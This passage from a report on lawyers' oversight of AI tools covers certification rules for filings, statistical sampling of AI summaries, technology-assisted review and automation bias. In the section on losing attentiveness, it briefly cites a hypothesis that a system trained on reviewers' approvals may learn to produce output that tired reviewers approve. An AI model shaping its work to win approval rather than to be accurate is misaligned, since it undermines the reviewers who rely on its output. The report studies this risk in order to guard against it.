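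Where the law requires judgment, the kernel can only check an argument's structure. In Heydari and Leowald's version of the test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce, the kernel can confirm that an argument addresses all five factors, but not whether the activity is economic. The structure itself is also open to dispute. Under their version, a non-economic activity fails the test regardless of the other factors, but the Supreme Court did not adopt a categorical rule in *United States v. Morrison* (2000).

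They have not yet compared the design with existing legal AI. For now, formal verification looks promising for deadlines, tax and eligibility rules. In the roofing brief, it could calculate when a reply is due, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether *Harrow* supports the contractor.

### What the signer has to certify

Courts disagree about whether lawyers need a special rule for AI. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rebukes Atty For Fake Citation In Latest AI Blunder* reports that the judges in *Park* thought such a rule was "not necessary" to inform a lawyer that her filings must be accurate. Some individual judges nevertheless require certificates about AI use, and the scope of these requirements can be unclear. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads one New York judge's order as possibly covering every preparatory use except research. A lawyer who used one tool to both research and draft a paragraph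 might not know what to disclose.

Florida replaced differing local requirements with a single rule for all filings. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case SC2026-0673, makes every signer represent that the legal authorities in a document "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June, and a companion order bars lower courts from adding their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The signer's statement that there are good grounds for the filing is limited to her knowledge and belief, but her statement about the authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who checked carefully but missed a fake case would therefore still have made a false representation, although the court could choose not to sanction her.

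The newest rule goes further. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, certifies that a human has independently verified that the authorities exist, the quotations and citations are accurate, each authority supports the proposition it is cited for, and the document complies with the relevant rules and ethical duties (Baker Botts, *Every Cite, Every Time*, 2026). The final version applies whether or not the filer used AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, which was true of the September draft.

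Other rules fall between these two. Since September 2026, Ontario lawyers have had to sign a statement that every authority in a written argument is genuine and supports the point it is cited for, according to Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules*. Texas has proposed a narrower rule that would cover invented citations, quotations and holdings, but not whether a real case supports the argument. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a policy against requiring filers to disclose AI use. The order created Part 161, whose optional model rule treats an AI user's signature as certifying that they did the required review. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges also require independent verification of evidence produced by AI.

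In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes no further AI rule for documents that name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, however, lawyers would have to declare that they did not use AI to prepare them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. This distinction makes sense, because checking citations cannot reveal whether software has changed a witness's account. The Council has not yet made final recommendations.

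Black (2026) argues in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* that the new rules are redundant because lawyers already had to read their filings and cite real law. She sees false citations as a failure of competence, which courts can punish under existing rules. Certificates also do little to stop someone willing to sign without checking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, a lawyer claims to check her citations manually against primary sources. The judge found this obviously false for the briefs in question, because any such check would have exposed the invented cases immediately.

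The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) argues for a certificate. A list of specific checks gives filers steps to build into their work, although the article acknowledges that nobody has shown it will reduce errors. The list should help people without lawyers most, since many will not know what a reasonable inquiry involves. The article also notes that the Fifth Circuit, which decided in 2024 that existing duties were enough, mistakenly cited a rule about bankruptcy appeals in its notice instead of the one on attorney discipline. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake, and the court has since corrected it.

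A list of checks is useful if it applies to every filing, even though Black is right that these duties are old. It avoids arguments about whether a grammar checker counts as AI, and it covers mistakes that people make without AI. Disclosing AI use adds little, because it does not show the judge whether anyone read the cases. A firm that files in several courts could follow the Tenth Circuit's list in all of them. The list covers contrary authority only indirectly, through the signer's ethical duties, so Mr Brandt should also record what he searched for and what he found.

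## Checking large volumes of work by sample

When a client is buying a company that has 4,000 contracts, Mr Brandt can't read them all the way he can read every case cited in a brief. ABA Formal Opinion 512 gives a similar example, in which a lawyer uses a generative AI tool to summarise numerous long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller subset, by reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the whole set.

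The example leaves out most of what she would need to know, including the size of the subset and whether "accurate" allows for any mistakes. Hoeflich (2024), in *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI*, urged caution until lawyers know more about what an acceptable test would be. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) objects that the example also ignores the consequences of missing a provision and whether the subset resembles the rest of the documents. The vendor might change the model, or the software that reads the files, between the test and the real work. The article would therefore require a recent test of the actual tool on the actual set of documents.

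A sample can reasonably replace full review when the system has produced many similar outputs, the firm can correct an error before it does lasting harm, and the responsible lawyer has stated in advance how many errors she will tolerate. A court filing does not meet the last two conditions, because the lawyer can't take it back and courts do not tolerate invented cases.

### How many outputs to check

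Suppose 5% of the system's summaries contain a serious error. Each randomly chosen summary then has a 0.95 chance of being free of one, and the chance that 59 of them are all free is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. If Mr Brandt checks 59 summaries and finds nothing seriously wrong, he can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. For a tolerance p, he needs the smallest n for which

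(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If 5% of a set of contracts contain errors, a reviewer who checks 59 of them, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% contain errors, the reviewer needs to check 299 for the same chance. The size of the whole set hardly matters, so 59 is about right for 4,000 contracts or 400,000 at the 5% error rate.

| Highest error rate the lawyer will accept | Outputs to check if she allows no errors | Outputs to check if she allows one |
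|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Allowing no errors keeps the sample small, but it rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, would fail the 59-output check about 45% of the time. If Mr Brandt checked 93 outputs and allowed one error, it would fail only about 24% of the time. He has to choose between these plans before he starts. If he checks 34 more outputs only when he finds one error in the first 59, a system with a 5% error rate will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

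### Technology-assisted review

Litigators faced the same problem before language models existed. The parties to a lawsuit must give each other relevant documents, a stage called discovery in the US and disclosure in England, and a large company may hold millions of emails. Lawyers used to search them by keyword and trust the result. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, describes a 1985 study in which experienced searchers went through 40,000 documents about a rail accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%.

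That percentage is recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either when relevant documents are rare. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on selecting scientific studies for literature reviews, gives the example of a language model that scored 96.17% for accuracy without finding any relevant studies. Almost all the studies were irrelevant, so a model could score well by rejecting everything.

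Technology-assisted review uses software that learns from human decisions to find relevant documents. A lawyer reads some documents and marks each one relevant or irrelevant. The software identifies features that distinguish the two groups and uses them to rank the rest. In early versions, lawyers trained the software until its predictions stabilized, then chose a score below which nobody would read the documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) refined continuous active learning, in which the lawyer can start with a short query or one relevant document. The software keeps presenting documents likely to be relevant and learns from each decision, until the lawyers have reviewed substantially all the relevant ones.

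The lawyers can check whether they have reached that point by sampling the documents they have discarded. Suppose they have found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 80,000. They draw 1,500 of the discards at random, and six are relevant.

missed documents ≈ (6 / 1,500) × 80,000 = 320

recall ≈ 9,000 / (9,000 + 320) ≈ 97%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only six documents. The 95% confidence interval for the missed documents runs from about 118 to 695, so recall could plausibly be from about 93% to 99%. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers found, so a low proportion of relevant documents among the discards does not by itself show that recall is high. Here the proportion is 0.4%, but if the lawyers had found only 400 relevant documents, the same sample would put their recall at 56%.

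### How courts came to accept it

In *Da Silva Moore*, five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its US public relations subsidiary for sex discrimination. The subsidiary had about three million emails to search. Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge, wrote what appears to have been the first opinion to approve technology-assisted review. The parties had agreed to use it but disagreed about how. The subsidiary wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this "a pig in a poke", because nobody could yet know how many important documents ranked lower.

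The parties agreed to start with a random sample of 2,399 emails, enough to estimate the share that were relevant to within two percentage points. Lawyers would then train the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each. Finally, they would check a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had discarded, looking for any that were highly relevant. The subsidiary agreed to show the plaintiffs all the documents from these steps, including the irrelevant ones, except those that were legally privileged.

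The plaintiffs complained that nobody had decided how many relevant documents could turn up in the final sample before the search counted as a failure. Peck thought it was too early to decide. He wrote that a single "hot" document might require more training or a different search, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. Severity does matter as well as number, but a party that has set no limit in advance can describe almost any result as good enough. Even if none of the 2,399 sampled documents had been relevant, 0.125% of the nearly three million discards could still have been, which is more than 3,500 documents.

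The plaintiffs also argued that the method would let the subsidiary's lawyers certify an incomplete production. Peck answered that the rule on discovery responses, Rule 26(g)(1)(B), requires a reasonable inquiry and a burden in proportion to the case, not completeness. With three million emails, he said, no lawyer could honestly certify completeness under any method. This is why a sample can be enough in discovery, even though Rule 11 requires a lawyer to read every authority she cites.

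Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck treated it as settled that courts would let a party use the method if it wanted to. *More Da Silva* (Pappas, 2015) calls that opinion a bookend to the first. England's High Court approved the method in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*.

### Whether people would have done better

Peck relied partly on *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The paper used results from a 2009 research exercise, hosted by a US government standards institute, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that fitted mock requests. Grossman and Cormack compared five searches by two teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, with the decisions that law students and professional reviewers had made on samples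 of the same documents. A senior lawyer settled any decision that a team appealed.

The technology-assisted searches had an average recall of 76.7%, against 59.3% for manual review, and an average precision of 84.7%, against 31.7%. People had to read only 1.9% of the documents for these searches. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. Most of the gap in recall came from two requests on which the professional reviewers did badly. On another request, the law students found 79.9% of the relevant documents and the Waterloo team found 67.3%, though that difference could also be due to chance.

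One limit of the study is that Cormack was assessing the work of his own Waterloo team. In *Humans Against the Machines* (2020), Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues disputed the study's conclusion. They argued that research had not shown the software to be simply better than people, and that nobody should use it without people to train it and do the final review. They also presented data in which lawyers' review improved the documents a party handed over. Grossman and Cormack alleged a "material error" in this work, which Keeling and colleagues denied.

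The critics are right that the 2011 comparison did not test software working alone, since Waterloo's reviewers read every document the team handed over. But this is a weak defence of having people read everything. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged that 65% of the misses were plain mistakes, 31% came from misreading the instructions, and only 4% were debatable. One reviewer had marked an email containing the words "I'll be shredding" as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

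Some researchers think that disagreements between reviewers reflect real uncertainty about what is relevant. *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) describes the dispute over this view and points out that the error remains whatever its cause. Either way, a recall figure depends on who graded the sample.

### Validating language models

The newest review tools need no training on lawyers' decisions. A lawyer describes what is relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document. This change does not remove the need for statistical validation, because a sample of the discarded documents measures what the review missed regardless of how the software chose. Some people have suggested that it does, a claim that an article in the National Law Review questions.

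In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues later compared the generative tool Relativity aiR with human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. The tool's recall was 89% and its precision 85%, but it was less consistent when sorting documents by issue. Both percentages measure agreement with the human reviewers, who may have been wrong.

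In June 2026, Keeling's firm, Redgrave, published a second test, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert lawyer read a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The tool had found 64 of those, a recall of 87.7%, while an older process that combined machine learning with junior lawyers had found 47, or 64.4%. Only the 73 relevant documents in the sample contribute to the recall estimates, so the confidence intervals were wide, at 77.9% to 94.2% for the new tool and 52.3% to 75.3% for the old process.

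The junior lawyers who reviewed the older software's choices caused most of its misses. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that these lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. Nobody had filtered the new tool's choices in this way. Without this filter, recall was 97.2% for the older software and 88% for the new tool; with it applied to both, recall was 64% and 59.5%. Cormack and Grossman are not neutral, because they recommend methods they developed themselves, but their objection to the original comparison is sound.

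The result also means that a firm has to draw its final sample from everything it is leaving out, including documents that people rejected. If Redgrave had sampled only the documents that the older software ranked too low, the search would have looked about 97% complete, even though the lawyers were going to hand over only 64% of the relevant documents.

No grader is a perfect standard either. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected between 60% and 81% both times, depending on the category. A firm that demands 99% recall may be asking for more consistency than its own expert has.

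### A procedure for the 4,000 contracts

Ms Doyle decides to accept serious errors in at most 1% of the summaries. She defines a serious error as a misstatement of any of five terms that the purchase price depends on, including any right a supplier has to end the contract if the company changes hands. At 20 minutes per contract, Mr Brandt will need about 100 hours to check 299 contracts, compared with 1,333 hours for all 4,000.

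He numbers the contracts and has a spreadsheet pick 299 at random, since the first 299 in the folder might all come from one office. He leaves out any contract that Ms Hale used to refine the system's instructions, because the system will probably do better on those.

He also draws extra contracts from groups where he expects trouble, such as poor scans and contracts in other languages, and reads all 50 of the most valuable contracts. He keeps these results apart from the random sample. Suppose 3,600 contracts are clean files with a 1% error rate and 400 are scans with a 15% rate. If he checked 150 of each and pooled the results, he would expect an error rate of 8%. The true rate for the whole set is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%, so he has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the contracts.

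Mr Brandt reads each contract and writes down the five terms before he opens the system's summary. Ms Doyle's test of the research system also leaves the system's answer until last. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, propose a way to compare software with manual review using a sample that does not predetermine the result. A second lawyer should regrade some of Mr Brandt's contracts, because experience does not guarantee consistent grading. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, observed trained barristers working on a major Irish case and found odd patterns of behaviour that might have affected the results if nobody had controlled them.

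Ms Doyle writes down what each result will lead to before she sees any of them.

| What Mr Brandt finds | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| No serious error in the 299 | Relies on the other summaries and corrects minor errors as staff find them |
| A serious error with a cause that affects an identifiable group, such as scans | Reads every contract in the group, then draws a fresh 299 from the rest |
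| A serious error with no clear cause | Reads all 4,000 contracts |
| An error that could ruin the deal on its own, in either the random or the extra draws | Reads the relevant clause in every contract, whatever the error rate |
| A change of model, instructions or file-reading software | Draws a fresh sample from the summaries produced after the change |

She allows only one fresh sample after a failure. Each new sample gives a system with a 1% error rate another chance, of almost 5%, to pass by luck, so a firm that kept sampling would eventually get a pass.

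Some work has no fixed total, such as the steady stream of letters to debtors that Garfield.AI plans to sample. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 letters a month and checks 59 of them at random, or about one in 17. If an update causes errors in 20% of letters, Mr Brandt will check five letters on average before he finds the first error, and by then the firm will have sent about 85. This may be acceptable if the error is a wrong reference number, which a second letter can correct. He should check any letter that ends a lease before it goes out.

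### When a sample gives false comfort

Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors, even serious ones. If four of the 4,000 summaries miss a clause that would let a major supplier walk away, a random sample of 299 will miss all four about 73% of the time. Even a sample with no errors is consistent with up to about 40 serious errors in the whole set. For clauses like this, Mr Brandt should search the text of every contract for the usual wording and read what he finds. This search targets the error that matters most, though it will miss clauses written in unusual language.

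The comparison with discovery is also weakest here. Relevant emails often repeat one another, so a party that misses 3% of them may lose little. Contract summaries don't duplicate one another, so a reviewer cannot find an error in the summary of one supply agreement by reading the other 3,999.

An average can also hide a fault that affects a whole group. Suppose the system misreads one supplier's template, and the company has 20 contracts with that supplier. They make up only 0.5% of the set, so the error rate could be within Ms Doyle's limit while everything she tells the client about that supplier is wrong. The random sample also has about a 21% chance of including none of the 20. People make errors of this kind too. In the Enron exercise, one request was about destroying documents. A reviewer marked an automatic full-mailbox warning that asked staff to delete unneeded items as irrelevant,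 although the senior lawyer in charge had decided that such warnings were relevant. Grossman and Cormack suggest that the reviewer may have read the request differently, and anyone who applied that reading consistently would have missed every such warning. Mr Brandt should therefore check at least one contract from every common template.

The system must not choose the sample used to check it. Some tools mark the outputs they rate as uncertain and send them to a person. If a tool marks 5% of its summaries and Mr Brandt corrects them all, he still learns nothing about the other 95%, some of which may be wrong even though the tool gave them high confidence ratings. To estimate the error rate, he needs a random sample from a list of everything the system produced, and neither the system nor its vendor can control the selection. He can review the marked outputs in addition to this sample.

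## Keeping human reviewers attentive and independent

Mr Brandt's checks protect clients only if he notices errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes that less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation found two forms of it: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its wrong advice. In legal review, Mr Brandt might not notice that a memo left out a precedent, or he might approve a false description of a case. A log can record that he reviewed 200 documents, but not how often he made either mistake.

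### Experiments with law students, lawyers and judges

The trial of Default Assistant, a tool for reviewing undefended debt claims, comes closest to Mr Brandt's job. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then checked 12 cases each against seven legal requirements. Some saw the tool's recommendations, with quotations from the file, and the others worked alone. Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the tool. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

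The aid helped more with some defects than with others. Aided students rejected 94% of the requests that exceeded what the original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for unaided students. They caught 63% of the defects involving the debtor's address, compared with 68% for unaided students, a difference of only one case.

The Los Angeles court that supplied the files had done worse than either group. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, and the files average 55 pages, so they would have to read about 14 pages a minute. Six of the 92 requests for judgment in one sample had defects serious enough to require rejection, and the court rejected none of them. Automation bias cannot explain these misses, because the attorneys worked without the tool. Lack of time probably explains some of them, although the students also had a checklist that the attorneys did not.

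Lawyers do not seem to be especially suspicious of machines. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, asked 1,019 people with experience in law or law enforcement to forecast whether defendants would commit another felony. Each person gave a forecast, received advice and could then revise the forecast. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey, and measured its influence as

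weight of advice = |final forecast − first forecast| / |advice − first forecast|

Someone who moved from 40% to 50% after advice of 60% gave that advice a weight of 0.5. The participants gave the algorithm's advice 6% more weight than the judge's, the same gap as in an earlier experiment with the general public. Whichever source the advice came from, 79% gave it a weight below 0.5. Participants' stated views of algorithms were a poor guide to their behavior. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had adopted the algorithm's forecasts completely. The experiment measured reliance, so it does not show how many wrong forecasts a careful lawyer would have caught.

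Evidence from real courtrooms is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who received none. The review concludes that existing studies do not suggest over-reliance. That is a fair reading for risk scores, but it may not apply to Mr Brandt, because he sees a finished argument that already looks like a decision. A judge who sees a score still has the case file and has to reach a decision.

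Generated text may well be harder to resist. An Australian study of law students' assignments, described in LSJ's *the sirens song of genai*, uses the term "verification drift" for readers checking less as they come to trust polished text. The researcher who marked the assignments missed several plausible errors himself until he had spent hours on each assignment. This is only one marker's experience, but in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), US public defenders also reported that misleading summaries were harder to detect than false citations.

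### Evidence from other kinds of work

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and were motivated to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. This should reassure a firm whose reviewers have time and care about the outcome, but an associate with 80 documents to clear by Friday also has an incentive to rush.

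Training or accountability may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The West Point sample had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy items, after adjusting for factors such as age and trust in AI. The two groups could differ in other ways, so the academy's training may not be the reason.

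Even a little extra work can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Legal software often creates this problem because a reviewer can approve a paragraph with one click but must find another case to reject it.

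### When errors become rare

Reviewers expect errors when they find them often, say in every third document. After 300 clean documents in a row, they will find it hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong. In the debt-claim trial, only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a missing link in the debt's chain of ownership, and the students missed half of these with or without the tool. Rarity may not be the cause, though, because checking the chain of ownership also took more reasoning than checking most other requirements.

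If attention falls in this way, clients may gain little from a better system. Suppose 5% of the system's documents contain an error and Mr Brandt misses 30% of these, so that 15 in every 1,000 documents reach clients with an error. An update then halves the error rate to 2.5%. If Mr Brandt relaxes and now misses 60%, the number reaching clients is still 15.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) gives the most recent account of how human reviewers lose their attentiveness and independence. It starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has for the moments when it fails. AI agents carry out many steps in a row, so a user has to follow a long stream of plans and actions and keep approving requests to continue. People tire of this and start to rely on shortcuts,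 such as treating fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also do less of the underlying work, and so lose the knowledge they would need to disagree.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next version on it, the system may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis from a position paper, and much of the research the paper cites concerns programmers and essay writers. But the early part of their account fits legal work well, because a partner who no longer researches a subject will gradually stop knowing which cases a memo on it should include.

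### What a second reviewer adds

Firms often respond to a missed error by adding another reader. How much this helps depends on whether the second person reads independently:

remaining error rate = system's error rate × share the first reviewer misses × share the second misses

If 5% of documents contain an error and the first reviewer misses 30% of them, 1.5% of documents still contain an error after the first review. An independent second reviewer who also misses 30% reduces this to 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45%. If the second reviewer trusts the first and misses 90% of the remaining errors, the rate falls only to 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.35%. The table assumes that each review takes 15 minutes per document.

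| Review | Errors left in 1,000 documents | Errors this review removes | Hours spent per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 15 | 35 | 7 |
| Second reviewer, independent | 4.5 | 10.5 | 24 |
| Second reviewer, trusts the first | 13.5 | 1.5 | 167 |

The firm could get the same benefit as the trusting second reviewer provides by reducing the share of errors Mr Brandt misses from 30% to 27%. A second reviewer can even make things worse. If Mr Brandt starts to miss 40% because he knows someone will read the document after him, and the second reviewer still misses 90%, the remaining error rate is 1.8%, higher than when he worked alone. The lawyers in the Chicago lead-paint case may have relied on each other in this way.

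The 0.45% is a best case, since errors that one careful person misses are often hard for anyone to see. To get close to it, the firm should have the second reviewer work from the sources and the draft without seeing Mr Brandt's notes. If the firm cannot do that for every document, an independent check of one citation in ten is probably more useful than a second reading of everything.

### The argument that oversight rules do harm

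Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argues that the evidence shows people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies require. The policies also let an agency defend a poor system by pointing to the official who reviews its output. When the system harms someone, the blame falls on that official, who did not choose the system and cannot change it. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the system. Some critics go further and claim that human review may itself add risk.

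The Los Angeles court shows how Green's argument could apply to legal work. If the court adopted an AI system and kept its attorneys at four minutes a case, it could truthfully say that an attorney reviewed every recommendation. The public would reasonably find this reassuring, even though the same attorneys had let all six seriously defective claims through.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, agrees that adding a person to a system often fails, but argues that this is a reason to design the person's role properly. The paper recommends that lawmakers decide what the person is there to do, such as correcting errors or giving someone a hearing, and regulate the person and machine together. On this view, oversight can work if the reviewer has enough time, the right information and the authority to refuse. The debt-claim trial supports this,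 since students with ten minutes, a checklist and quotations from the file caught most of the tool's mistakes.

The reply is convincing about what good oversight can achieve, but Green is right that merely requiring human review does not produce it. His argument applies more strongly to Mr Brandt, who may have to check whatever arrives, than to Ms Doyle, who chose the system and can suspend it. If Mr Brandt has too little time and no power to delay a filing, his name on the checking record mainly protects the people who set the deadline. The firm should therefore have to show how many errors he catches, as it would for the software.

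### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 14(4)(b), they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

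The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. The list also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, and some systems for policing and asylum decisions. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not included. Gultekin-Várkonyi describes how Julien Neals, a US federal judge, withdrew an opinion in July 2025 that contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. An EU court that used AI to research or draft such an opinion would generally be using a high-risk system.

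Much law-firm use of AI falls outside Article 14, because a firm that uses AI to research a brief, review a contract or advise a client acts for the client, not for a judicial authority. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that the provision on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems. The provision could cover a lawyer sitting as an arbitrator, even if it does not cover her colleagues when they use the same product.

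These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including those in courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the rule on automation bias may be difficult to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a single decision will rarely prove bias. A judge who agreed with a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Proof usually requires many decisions, and perhaps an expert in behavioural psychology. A court or firm that keeps its reviewers' results over time would have much better evidence than one that only holds a signed policy.

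### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning reviewers takes little effort, but it seems to have a narrow effect. Scientific American reports that Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising academic sources and at complex mathematics. The warned students checked the summaries significantly more often, but not the mathematics. Some said they already trusted AI at mathematics, and others blamed the time limit. Bad experiences may have more effect than warnings. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But people who check more also find more fabrications, so the survey can't show which came first.

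A stronger approach is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the system's. Mr Brandt already does this when he writes down a contract's terms before opening the summary. For a brief, he can read each case and write one sentence on what it decided before he reads the draft's description. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to settle on the first answer they see. They cite earlier research but did not test it themselves. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, all participants committed to a forecast before seeing the advice, and most stayed closer to their forecast than to the advice. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment does not show that the order made participants more independent.

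Independence also helps only if the reviewer knows something useful. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address did not predict misconduct particularly well. A firm should therefore count how many of Mr Brandt's corrections were right, as well as how many he made.

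To measure directly how often Mr Brandt misses errors, Mr Pike, who receives the firm's error reports, inserts known mistakes into some drafts and counts how many Mr Brandt finds. If Mr Brandt misses six of 20, his measured miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. With 30 misses in 100, it would run from about 21% to 40%, so a small firm may need a year of results to get a more precise estimate. Planting errors might also keep him alert by making errors less rare, though Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method, do not test this either. They warn that monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance. A more immediate danger in a law firm is that a planted error reaches a court. Mr Pike should plant errors only in copies of closed matters, or block the document from leaving the firm until he has removed them.

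Limits on workload probably matter most, although the evidence is indirect. The research assistants who prepared the answers for the debt-claim trial averaged 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys. No study establishes how many documents a reviewer should handle per day. A firm can set its own limit by having Mr Brandt review the same kind of document at different speeds and seeing when his catch rate drops. It should also look into any sudden fall in the time he spends per document, which could mean that he is tired or that he has become better at the work.

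Requiring the reviewer to record reasons is worthwhile if he has to read some of the case to write them. He can write "checked" without opening the case, but would find it difficult to write "page 1341 supports this, but only for oral contracts." The firm should ask for a reason when he approves a citation as well as when he rejects one. If only rejections need a reason, each correction takes him extra effort, and people in the labelling experiment corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more work.

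Rotation has the weakest support. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, which is reasonable because boredom and loss of practice are both part of the problem. But a new reviewer doesn't know the case and may miss a wrong fact that Mr Brandt would have recognised at once. Rotating reviewers only between matters avoids most of this risk.

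### How juniors learn to review work they no longer do

Partners can review research because they once did a great deal of it. If the system does most of the research, Ms Hale may become a supervisor without that practice. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* reports on a consultancy's study in which dependence on AI appeared to be impairing judgment, particularly among junior lawyers. The study relied on interviews with 16 senior figures at commercial firms, so it is better evidence of what leaders worry about than of what juniors can do.

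In the Minnesota trial, by contrast, students who had used AI to summarise the law later wrote better memos without AI than students who had summarised it themselves, according to Minnesota Law. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a stronger foundation for the later work. But both tasks concerned the same legal problem, so a better summary could have improved the memo without improving the students' legal skills. The researchers did not follow the students over time or test whether they could find errors in someone else's research.

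Until better evidence exists, a firm can protect the skill by having reviewers do some of the research by hand. If Ms Hale researches one memo in ten this way, the firm loses only a tenth of the time the system saves. She can then run the same question through the system and compare the results, which shows her what it tends to miss and gives the firm another question for its tests.

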